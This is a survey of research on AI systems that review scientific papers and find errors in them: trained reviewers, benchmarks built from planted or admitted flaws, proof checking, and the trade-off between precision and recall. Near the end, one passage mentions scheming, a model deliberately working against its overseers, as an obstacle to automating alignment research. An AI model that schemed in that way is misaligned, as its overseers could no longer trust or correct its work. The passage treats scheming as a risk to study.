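For *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) collected 141,000 reviews of 36,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. They kept about 79,000 reviews, mostly by dropping those whose reviewers had reported low confidence. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write the review when given the paper's text and a blank review form. OpenAI used the same imitation method to train its critics of summaries, but with much shorter inputs.

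Prompted models write generic and overly positive reviews, according to the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), which is one reason to train critics on expert reviews. OpenReviewer's training corrected the overly positive scores. On 400 new papers, OpenReviewer and the human reviewers both gave an average score of 5.4 out of 10, while the Llama model without this training averaged 8.1. OpenReviewer's score differed from the mean human score for the same paper by an average of 0.96 points, compared with 2.95 for the Llama model.

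A program that gave every paper 5.4 would have done about as well as OpenReviewer. The human scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, and in a normal distribution the average distance from the mean is 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.96 points here. OpenReviewer had learned how harsh reviewers are on average, but these scores don't show that it could tell a sound paper from a flawed one. Idahl and Ahmadi also asked GPT-4o which of two reviews was closer to the human ones, and it chose OpenReviewer's over those of four general models 60% to 76% of the time. This test also measures resemblance to human reviews, which they concede may not equal quality.

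Many criticisms in reviews are mistaken or minor. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) collected 23,215 comments on the soundness of 989 ICLR papers, 62% of them from human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 judged that 27% of all the comments, human and model together, were correct and raised a serious concern about a main claim. Another 28% were correct but less important, and 45% rested on a false or uncertain premise. In a check on 226 comments, GPT-5.4's labels agreed with those of three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

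Imitation also favours stock phrases. "The paper is technically sound" fits thousands of papers, so a model can lower its training loss by predicting such sentences without examining the paper. This may be why *Reviewer2* (2024) reports that standard fine-tuning made reviews less specific. To address this, it uses one fine-tuned model to choose which aspects of the paper to discuss and another to write the review.

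### Breaking a paper's logic

Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested whether automatic reviewers notice bad reasoning by altering papers so that the evidence no longer supported the claims. Their study, *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, appeared in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2026. They treated a paper as a chain in which a method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a finding. They used GPT-4o-mini to extract this chain from each paper, break one link and edit the matching passages, leaving the rest unchanged.

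The edits were small. One paper reported that a speech model outperformed text-only baselines and earlier speech models, and the edit changed this to "all existing models". Another reported a 5% gain in accuracy on a mathematics test, and the edit added a claim of a 7% gain that no experiment had shown. A third edit lowered a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, which undermined the conclusion drawn from that score.

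Dycke and Gurevych made 391 flawed copies of 133 papers accepted at leading conferences on AI and language processing. They also made 540 copies with harmless changes, such as British spelling, passive sentences, minor language errors or a different layout. Three researchers checked a sample of the flawed copies and judged that 90% of the edits damaged the papers' soundness. Their agreement on this question was low, at 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because some edits were ambiguous, such as adding the word "significant".

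Each system reviewed the original and all its copies. Dycke and Gurevych compared the number of remarks about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. For each measure,

effect = mean change after flawed edits − mean change after harmless edits.

A good reviewer should make more remarks about soundness in a flawed copy, praise it less and give it a lower score.

Only two of the 12 systems had trained on peer reviews. Reviewer2 combines two models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B. DeepReviewer is a version of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 that also trained on synthetic reasoning about papers. Nine others were general models with a reviewing prompt, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The last, TreeReviewer, splits the work among several prompted copies of GPT-4o-mini.

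None of the 12 showed a significant effect on any of the three measures. Before correction for multiple testing, two of the 36 results had a p-value below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. Reviewer2 had the largest average effect relative to its normal variation, but this ranking ignores the direction of the effect, so a reviewer that praised flawed papers more would also rank highly. Reviewer2's p-values ranged from 0.15 to 0.64.

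### How much the null result shows

Dycke and Gurevych checked their test with an artificial reviewer that always comments on the introduced flaw and lowers its score. The test detected this reviewer on all three measures. It could still miss a reviewer that notices only some of the flaws. If the 931 copies are treated as independent, the standard error of the effect is about

√(1/391 + 1/540) ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

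so an effect must reach about 0.13 standard deviations to be significant, and more after the correction. Suppose a reviewer's score for copies of the same paper varies with a standard deviation of one point. If it noticed one flaw in ten and deducted a full point each time, its average score would fall by 0.1 points, too little to detect.

The two trained reviewers were especially inconsistent. When Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of a paper and a harmlessly edited copy, only 27% of the distinct statements in DeepReviewer's two reviews appeared in both. The figure was 32% for Reviewer2 and between 39% and 57% for the prompted models measured. Part of the difference comes from the settings, because the trained reviewers ran with some random variation in their wording and the prompted models with as little as possible. The study had no human baseline. The people who checked the edits saw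 them highlighted, so their judgments don't show how often a human reviewer would have noticed the edits unaided.

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) later measured detection directly in *ProReviewer*, by counting how often reviews of 115 of the altered papers listed the planted error as a weakness. They retrained several reviewing systems from the same base model, Qwen3-8B, on the same ICLR papers. CycleReviewer and DeepReview (the system behind DeepReviewer) learn by imitation, while ReviewRL and ProReviewer also use reinforcement learning.

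| System | Model | Planted errors mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | Qwen3-8B, imitation | 2% |
| DeepReview | Qwen3-8B, imitation | 5% |
| ReviewRL | Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 17% |
| ProReviewer | Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 27% |
| Three prompted systems | Qwen3.5-397B, no review training | 15–21% |

These rates suggest that some reviewers notice such flaws, but rarely enough that a comparison of average scores could miss the effect. The rates may be slightly too high, since a generic complaint about overclaiming could count as a mention. Counting how often the same complaint appears in reviews of the unaltered papers would correct for this, as in Mohammadi's paired discrimination.

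Another study also found low figures for imitation. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), two open models tuned on machine-learning papers detected under 3% of planted errors, even in machine-learning papers. *PRISM* (2026) reports a better result for DeepReview, whose recall of critical flaws was statistically indistinguishable from that of human reviewers at all three venues tested. Human reviewers also miss many flaws, so matching them may not require a high detection rate.

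### Scoring writing by stated criteria

In *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) report much better generalization for models that score scientific writing. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, SciRM and SciRM-Ref, on 58,712 examples. In some examples, the model judges whether a related-work section describes its cited papers consistently. In others, it scores a reviewer's comment from 1 to 5 for how helpful, specific, verifiable or actionable it is. Every prompt contains the criterion, a scoring guide and an example for each possible score. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for matching the reference label. SciRM-Ref has an extra training stage in which it reconsiders its first judgment and earns the highest reward for correcting a mistake.

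Şahinuç and colleagues tested generalization to new criteria by removing two from the training data: how actionable a comment is and how clearly it identifies the relevant part of the paper. The resulting model still beat most of the untrained models on both. They also tested SciRM and SciRM-Ref on two new tasks. One was to decide whether two summaries of a paper's novelty reach the same verdict. The other was to judge whether a revised paragraph followed an instruction and improved on the original. The table shows accuracy, and its first two columns cover tasks from training.

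| Model | Related work | Review comments | Novelty verdicts | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| SciRM | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| SciRM-Ref | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The two summaries agreed in 56 of the 76 novelty pairs, so a program that always answered "same verdict" would also score 0.74, and the novelty result is therefore not evidence of transfer. SciRM did worse than the untrained model. The result on revisions is more convincing because it covers 6,184 judgments and both trained models beat their base by 5 points. Their gains on the two training tasks averaged about 14 points, so roughly a third of the benefit carried over. However, Qwen3-8B, an untrained model from the next generation, scored higher than both on revisions, at 0.81.

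Scoring by stated criteria transfers more easily because the prompt supplies much of what changes between tasks. For example, one test comment complained that a paper's evaluation datasets contained only short outputs, "a slightly limited setting for the claims". The scoring guide assigned a 1 to comments that leave authors unsure what to do. SciRM correctly gave this comment a 1, while the untrained model gave it a 3. Neither model had to read the paper or decide whether the complaint was true.

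A model reviewing a paper for broken logic gets no such help. It must choose which claim to check and find the relevant result, perhaps many pages away. It must then compare the two, recognize that they don't fit, and judge the mismatch important enough to mention. Learning to apply a scoring guide to a short passage gives a model little practice at any of these steps except the comparison.

### Training data, base model or the form of a review

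The comparison by Fang and colleagues suggests that what a model trains on matters. All four retrained systems shared a base model and a set of training papers, but those that used reinforcement learning found several times as many planted errors. Their reward included an AI judge's ratings of technical depth and of how well each criticism was tied to the paper. However, the reward was not the only difference, because ProReviewer also learned from examples written by a much larger model and reads a paper in many steps. The test also left out the base model, Qwen3-8B, without retraining, so the comparison does not show whether the two imitation-trained systems lost an ability that the base model had or whether the base model never had it.

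Ryu and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward more cleanly. They trained their reviewer, PaperCritic, first to imitate the correct and serious comments in their dataset, then by reinforcement learning. The reward was an F1 score that combined precision, the share of PaperCritic's comments that other models judged correct and serious, with recall, the share of the reference comments that it covered. PaperCritic scored 45.1 on new ICLR papers. The score fell to 25.7 when the researchers changed only the precision part, counting a comment if it matched a reference comment. According to GPT-5.4, which graded the results, rewarding correct criticism therefore worked much better than rewarding resemblance to earlier reviews. GPT-5.4's judgments had also helped to train one of the reward models, but a different grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave PaperCritic a similar score of 44.4.

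The same study measured transfer from ICLR papers to other work. All figures are F1 except those for stories, which are recall.

| Qwen3-4B | ICLR papers | Nature-family papers | Code review | Legal contracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.2 | 22.7 | 7.2 | 13.8 | 78 |
| After imitation | – | 26.8 | 1.5 | 8.9 | 74 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45.1 | 58.7 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 90 |

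Compared with the untrained model, PaperCritic gained 33.9 points on ICLR papers and 36.0 on papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, so the skill carried over fully to other sciences. The transfer ratio was only about 0.1 for code and 0.2 for contracts, and most of the gains in those two domains came from recall. On contracts, recall rose from 15.0% to 37.3%, while precision rose only from 13.7% to 14.7%, which could happen if PaperCritic simply made more criticisms.

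Training by imitation alone lowered scores on code, contracts and stories, even though the examples contained only comments that GPT-5.4 had judged correct and serious. So noise in the reviews can't be the whole problem. Training a model to reproduce comments on machine-learning papers seems to narrow the range of flaws it finds, much as CriticGPT learned to omit kinds of bug that were rare in its training data.

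Performance also depends on the base model. Claude Opus 5, with no special training as a reviewer, covered 74% of the reference comments on ICLR papers, compared with 51% for PaperCritic. However, only 29% of Claude Opus 5's comments were correct and serious, compared with 47% of PaperCritic's. In Dycke and Gurevych's test, neither DeepReviewer nor Phi-4, the model it was built from, showed a significant effect, so there is no sign that training on reviews gave Phi-4 the tested skill or removed it.

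The format of a review may lead a model to leave out errors it has detected. ProReviewer keeps a log of claims, questions and findings as it processes a paper, and Fang and colleagues found that it sometimes recorded the planted error in the log but omitted it from the final review. Dycke and Gurevych similarly argue that because reviewers weigh many factors, a complaint about limited novelty might displace one about faulty logic.

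An experiment could separate these causes by varying one at a time. Researchers could train copies of the same base model on ordinary reviews, on only those criticisms that experts had confirmed, and on descriptions of planted flaws, and keep one copy without this training as a control. Repeating this with a stronger base model would show how much the base contributes. Each model would then read the altered papers and their originals under three instructions: write a full review, list any claims that the results don't support, or judge one given claim against one given result. A model that succeeds only at the last task can recognize a broken argument but can't find it in a paper. If it also lists unsupported claims correctly but leaves them out of a full review, the review format is causing the omission. If it fails at all three tasks, changing the instructions won't help, and comparing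 the training sets and base models would show whether better data or a stronger model would.

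## Finding errors in whole research papers

Most systems tested on whole papers are general models given a prompt, not trained critics, so their results are a baseline that critique training must improve on. The reviewer models trained on ICLR papers fall far short of that baseline. The best of them mentioned 27% of planted errors, though it started from a much weaker base model than most of the systems described here.

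The wording of the prompt also affects how many errors a model finds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open models on manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. Asking for verification instead of an ordinary review raised Pixtral-Large's detection rate from 14% to 25% in one input format and from 18% to 25% in the other. A base model with an ordinary reviewing prompt would therefore be too weak a baseline for judging a trained critic.

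### Errors planted to break a claim

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had language models plant errors in 623 papers accepted at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each listed a paper's main claims from its source text. For each claim, they wrote one error that undermined it, changing several passages if necessary to keep the paper coherent. The model that planted an error then tried to find it, and the researchers discarded every error it found. About a third of Gemini's errors and 5% of GPT-5's passed this and the other filters. Keeping at most one error per paper from each model left 713 paper-error pairs, 448 from Gemini and 265 from GPT-5.

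An error can affect passages that nobody edited. A changed description of an algorithm's aim, for example, may contradict a statement about its running time elsewhere. The model that planted the error therefore listed every passage it affected. The models being tested read the finished PDF and returned up to ten suspicious passages, most serious first. An error counted as found if a language model judged that one of these passages matched the error, or if the wording was close enough to an affected passage by this measure:

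similarity = 1 − (word edits needed to turn one passage into the other) ÷ (words in the longer passage).

The threshold was 0.5. On 253 results where two human annotators agreed with each other, the automatic method disagreed with them only seven times.

| Model | First passage only | First three | Up to ten | Median passages returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
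| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

Much of GPT-5's lead over Gemini comes from the length of its lists. It beat Gemini by 19 points when all ten passages counted, but by 3.5 points when only the first three counted.

The filter also makes these scores lower than they would be on a random set of planted errors, because it kept the errors that a leading model had missed. OpenAI's contractors chose bugs for CriticGPT in a similar way. GPT-5 found 31% of its own surviving errors in the final test, although it had missed all of them in an earlier run. The final test was more lenient about what counted as a match, but part of the difference is probably luck, since a model that misses an error once may well find it on another attempt.

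### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) worked with Claude and a list of 62 error types to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers. General models found nearly all the errors in the first set, so Litvak made later versions harder, partly by deleting text. In one paper, Litvak removed the sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated, which a careful reviewer would need to judge the results.

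The table shows some of the results, including those for two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

| System | Errors caught | Comments made | Comments per error caught | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 | about $50 |
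| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 | subscription |

Litvak did not measure precision, since nobody had catalogued the flaws already in the original papers. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, and the table can't show how many of the extra comments were worth reading.

Litvak points out that Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found very similar results in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, with a best recall of 71.6%. They planted errors in papers from eight subjects, including genomics, econometrics and pure mathematics. Their best system, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, goes through a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions, assumptions and claims. With a single prompt and without this system, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors, which is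 the fairer comparison with Litvak's 66% for the same model without reasoning.

The near-identical top scores are therefore partly a coincidence. A score of 71 out of 100 has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and more if errors in the same paper tend to be equally hard to find. The two studies also used different types of error. Nguyen and colleagues counted an error as found only if the reviewer quoted the altered text and explained the problem, a rule that would be hard to apply to deleted text. The results for Reviewer3 are better evidence of agreement, because both studies tested it and it caught 30% of Litvak's errors and 26.5% of Nguyen's.

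Both sets probably include some listed errors that aren't real. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of theirs by hand and judged that 33 were real errors, two were not and five were ambiguous. Litvak spot-checked the psychology errors but did not verify all 100.

### Errors that authors admitted

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built SPOT, a test on natural errors, from withdrawn preprints and from PubPeer, a website where readers point out problems in published papers. They kept an error only if the paper itself contained enough information to reveal it and its authors had acknowledged it. SPOT has 83 papers from 2024 onwards and 91 errors, of which 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

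OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. No other model's recall exceeded about 10%. Objections that matched no listed error counted as false even if the flaw was real, so Son and colleagues had experts examine some of them. In the papers they examined, most of these objections were indeed wrong. One mathematics paper had been withdrawn over a gap in its central argument, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro objected only to a section that the gap did not affect. In a chemistry paper, o3 reported a contradiction between an ideal acid concentration of at most 0.016 M and the 0.2 M used, but the lower figure described the final mixture and the higher one the acid before mixing. The experts found only one correct objection that was not on the list, to a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres.

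A year later, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, reported much higher recall on a part of SPOT made up of 26 mathematics and computer-science papers with 29 errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%) in a single call, and the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which uses the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

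PAT first divides a paper into segments by theme and gives the harder segments more computation. Separate review agents then check each segment, with the whole paper available as context. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch invented references and theorems. In one paper on Banach spaces, a single model call accepted a false claim about a class of linear maps, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

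With only 29 errors, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 38% to 72% for the single call and 74% to 96% for PAT. The comparison with the 2025 results is less certain still. Jayaram and colleagues list SPOT's original 21.1% beside their own results, but that number covers all 91 errors, including 27 duplicated figures, of which o3 found none in four attempts. It found 63% of the equation and proof errors in four attempts. If these errors made up the same share of its successes in one attempt as in four, o3 would have found about 30% of them in one attempt. Jayaram and colleagues also graded more leniently, accepting any description logically equivalent to the known error, and they warn that their numbers are not directly comparable with the original results. Newer models have clearly become useful at this task, but a jump from 21% to 55% overstates the improvement.

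Withdrawal notices are also public, so a newer model may have seen some of them in training.

### Checking a proof one piece at a time

While PAT divides a paper by theme, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) divides a proof by its logic. Programs such as Lean can check a fully formal proof mechanically, but translating current research into their language can take months or years. Pseudo-formalization keeps ordinary mathematical language and copies only the structure of a formal proof.

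A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each of which states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The rewritten proof also records which modules rely on which others, and these dependencies can't be circular. The model compares this version with the original and repairs any differences, since a careless rewrite could add or remove an error. It then checks each module separately, assuming the results that module relies on are true. Finally, a calibration step collects the objections and selects those serious enough to report.

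In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma cited this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement and not the second. The two statements were far apart in the original solution. The module for the lemma put them side by side, and the checker caught the mistake.

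To test the method on research, Barkallah and colleagues built ArxivMathGradingBench from 100 mathematics papers posted between 2023 and 2025. Each paper's authors had later posted a new version with a note about correcting a particular lemma, theorem or proposition, and these notes give the locations of 109 errors. The verifier, GPT-5.4 mini, read the PDF and listed the locations of suspected errors. The researchers ran it up to eight times on each paper and combined the lists.

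After eight runs, the pseudo-formal method and a plain prompt each missed roughly 40% of the known errors. The pseudo-formal method had higher recall and fewer false alarms, and it had the same advantages with stronger and weaker versions of GPT-5.4 on a subset of 35 papers. Both methods reported several errors per paper that matched no correction. The number of unmatched reports is an upper limit on false alarms, because authors may not have noticed or mentioned every mistake. Recall may be overstated, because the test checks only the location of a reported error. For example, a verifier that objected to five of a paper's 20 numbered results at random would include the faulty one a quarter of the time.

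FirstProofGradingBench is a smaller test that also checks the reasons given for each error. It contains 16 proofs that AI systems wrote for unpublished research problems, with 24 errors that mathematicians identified and described. With GPT-5.5, one run of the pseudo-formal method found 66% of the errors at a precision of 77%, while a plain prompt found 54% at a precision of 76%. The difference in recall is about three errors. Precision is measured directly here, provided that the referees missed no errors. But Barkallah and colleagues kept only proofs on which all the referees agreed, which probably left out the harder cases, and they dropped one AI system because its proofs contained so many errors.

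### Results by field and type of error

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* gives a direct comparison of two fields. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found these percentages of planted errors in each:

| Field | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 27 | 91 | 71 | 56 | 61 |
| Machine learning | 60 | 87 | 71 | 76 | 73 |

The model found mathematical errors equally well in both fields, and numerical errors about equally well. Its lower score in astrophysics came from citation errors and general errors, and finding these may depend more on knowing the field and its literature. Each field had about 180 planted errors, so the score for each type is based on a few dozen.

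Nguyen and colleagues found a different pattern for numbers and formulas. The table gives GPT-5.5's recall on their 24-paper set, first with a single prompt and then with OpenAIReview.

| Type of error | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small change to a formula or number | 45.8% | 47.3% |

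The running summary helped with errors that spread across a paper but hardly helped with a flipped sign or a wrong index. Claude Code may have scored high on numerical errors because it can run calculations, which OpenAIReview does not do. The doubtful planted errors were also concentrated among numerical edits and empirical claims, so some "missed" numerical errors may not have been errors.

How well a model finds a type of error also depends on the format in which it receives the paper. In *Not Search, But Scan*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,800 questions about errors in 715 papers. On errors in computation and formulas, GPT-5 scored 13.8 out of 100 with images of the pages but 4.7 with text extracted by a scanning program, because extraction garbles formulas and tables. On most other types of error, models did better with text. In SPOT, o3 found no duplicated figures,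 while GPT-4.1, which was far weaker than o3 on proofs, found 44% of them in four attempts.

Missing information is especially hard to notice. Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's errors, all of which were deletions. In one case, a paper's statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure and exclusion had been removed. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the favourable ones.

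### Spending more computation

Running a model again sometimes finds more errors. On SPOT, o3 found 18% of the errors in one attempt and 38% in four. But when Litvak ran general models three times on the psychology papers, the extra runs found nothing new. The newer models may be more consistent, or Litvak's settings may have allowed little variation between runs. Longer reasoning had no clear effect either. GPT-5.5's score rose from 66 to 71 and GPT-5.4's fell from 60 to 56, but both changes are small enough to be chance.

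Organizing the review process helped more reliably. OpenAIReview raised recall by 12 points for GPT-5.5 and by 25 points for the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose recall then reached 55.8%, close to that of GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. PAT's gain on SPOT was 34 points, but it was measured on only 29 errors.

Combining different models also caught more errors, since they miss different ones. Six models running OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the planted errors, 11.7 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 alone. In Litvak's test, the general models together caught 91 errors, and all the systems combined caught 93. But the 11 systems on Litvak's full list made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 360 per paper, including duplicates.

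Jayaram and colleagues explain why this matters with an example. Suppose each run produces ten objections and has a 10% chance of including the one critical error. After ten runs, a person has about 100 objections to check. If the runs are independent, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that the critical error is among them.

### Why corrected papers are a biased sample

An error enters SPOT or ArxivMathGradingBench only if the paper's authors admitted it and a public note gives its location. Both therefore exclude errors that nobody has noticed or that authors still dispute. SPOT's automatic filters reduced more than 27,000 candidate reports to 273, mostly by excluding older papers and errors that only outside evidence could reveal. Authors' responses and a manual check then reduced these to 83 papers.

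The direction of the bias is unclear. Known errors may be easier to find than average because a person found them, or harder because the authors missed them at first. They also vary in importance. In ArxivMathGradingBench, one author reports only minor corrections to a theorem and a lemma, while another reports a mistake that leaves it unknown whether the main result is true.

Every paper in these samples also contains an error, so the tests don't show how often a reviewer would flag sound papers. Jayaram and colleagues argue that a single model call on every submission to the preprint server arXiv would have caught more than half of the errors in the retracted papers. But fatal errors are presumably rare among all submissions, so most of the alarms could be false, as with the detectors of rare bugs described earlier.

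Planted errors avoid this selection but introduce another kind. Nguyen and colleagues note that a language model may plant mistakes that are easy for other language models to spot. Litvak spread errors evenly across categories, although some kinds are surely more common than others in real papers.

### Recall without precision

FLAWS allows only ten short passages per paper, so a model can't raise its recall by objecting to everything. Li and colleagues instead reduce a model's score for objections unrelated to the known error. Two such objections multiply the score by 0.81, three by 0.44 and five by about 0.04. This penalty may be too harsh, because an unrelated objection can be correct. Still, it shows how much the choice of measure matters, since the highest average in their test, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was only 30.3 out of 100.

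Tools designed to be selective score worse when only recall is measured. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is why Reviewer3 scored low, since it reports only a few high-priority problems per paper. By contrast, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made about 16 comments on the first ten pages of even highly rated or much-cited conference papers, and 22 on weaker ones. The number of comments therefore gives some indication of quality, but an author who receives 16 still has to work out which ones matter.

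User votes are the main evidence on precision at a larger scale. A public version of OpenAIReview, running Claude Opus 4.6, showed 27,587 comments on 1,100 papers. Users voted on only 690 comments (2.5%), with 407 votes in favour and 283 against. A language model classified the negative votes by likely cause, attributing 39% to false alarms and 17% to trivial complaints. These figures are weak evidence about the rest of the comments because so few received votes and the voters were self-selected.

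Authors can also value feedback that is often wrong. Google offered earlier versions of PAT to people submitting papers to STOC, a theoretical computer-science conference, and to ICML. More than 90% of those who answered a survey called the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML said that it was mostly or entirely factual. Among respondents, 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML reported a substantial gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. An author who knows the proof can dismiss a false objection quickly, and finding one real error may be worth the effort. A referee who doesn't know the proof would need much longer to check each objection.

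The newest models in Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were run in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 of the errors, fewer than the 59 found by the older Opus 4.6, but it also made about a quarter fewer comments. In Ryu and colleagues' test on ICLR papers, the even newer Claude Opus 5 had high recall but low precision. If that holds for other papers, critique training has more room to improve precision than recall.

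## What follows for judging novel research

The tests of error-finding in whole papers rely on errors that someone planted or that an author later admitted. Novel research has no list of errors and no known result to compare it with. Its worst flaw may be in the question or the measure rather than in any one step, or it may be the lack of an experiment that the researchers never ran. Experts also disagree about which flaws matter. NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second run would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

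### A sound study of the wrong thing

Suppose some researchers claim that a new training method makes a model more honest. They ask it 1,000 factual questions, each with pressure to give a false answer, such as a user who insists that the false answer is right. The model gives the false answer 520 times before training and 360 times after. The code is correct, the questions did not appear in the training data, and a drop of 16 percentage points on 1,000 questions is far too large to be due to chance.

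However, a false answer is a lie only if the model knows the truth. In this invented study, the new training also happened to teach the model some facts:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer the model knows | 600 | 800 |
| Lies about those | 120 | 160 |
| False answers from ignorance | 400 | 200 |
| All false answers | 520 | 360 |
| Share of known answers it lies about | 20% | 20% |

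The model learned more but lies as readily as before. A critic could check the code, recompute the statistics and compare every number in the text with the tables without finding a mistake. The flaw would show only if the researchers also asked each question without pressure, to learn what the model believes, and the paper doesn't include that experiment.

A conceptual flaw is a flaw in the question, the measure or the inference from result to claim, and it remains even when the researchers carry out every step correctly. It often has no single location, so a test that checks whether the critic quoted the right passage can't score it. It is also a matter of degree, because no measure is perfect. *The hard part isn’t noticing when papers are bad* says that every paper has questionable methods if you look hard enough. These matter only if they undermine the main claim, and the essay's author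 often concludes after a closer look that they don't. Recall and precision don't capture this difference if they count trivial and fatal objections equally.

### The arguments for and against critics

McAleese and colleagues assume that people can usually judge an answer faster and more easily than they can write an ideal one. The case for critics also assumes that confirming a stated flaw is easier than finding it. If so, a critic can search for flaws, and people can use it to judge work they couldn't judge alone. A researcher who hadn't thought of asking the questions without pressure might see the point as soon as a critic suggested it.

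McAleese and colleagues chose code for CriticGPT as part of OpenAI's plan to build an AI system that would do alignment research, which they expected to involve a lot of programming. Their stated goal was a method for long, open-ended tasks with no known right answer.

One reason for hope, given in the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on the evaluation methods themselves, including methods that help people supervise AI. The essay also discusses two obstacles: evaluation failures and scheming, in which a model deliberately works against the people overseeing it.

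McAleese and colleagues also supply much of the sceptical argument. Besides their concern about obscure claims, they warn that raters may not notice important problems that a critique leaves out. Critics would then learn the flaws that people already notice, and nobody could label the flaws that people miss. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who similarly argue that automated research can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets errors pass undetected.

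Critics trained on ratings can learn more than what people already notice, because people can recognize an overlooked flaw once a critique states it, as reviewers of the "flawless" answers seem to have done. But raters can reward a critique for mentioning a flaw only if the critic sometimes mentions it. If one critique in 100 mentions a missing experiment, a rater who compares three critiques will see it mentioned in only about 3% of comparisons. In the rest, the critic learns nothing about that flaw unless the rater thinks of it on their own.

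### Checking a stated flaw in a proof

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of results, selected after OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that proofs that had not been formally checked could contain errors.

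OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts with finding the error. This kind of flaw fits the hopeful argument well because someone had to find the right calculation among hundreds of dense manuscripts, but a specialist who knows where to look can check a sign fairly quickly.

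Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because it's unclear how many manuscripts anyone had read closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious.

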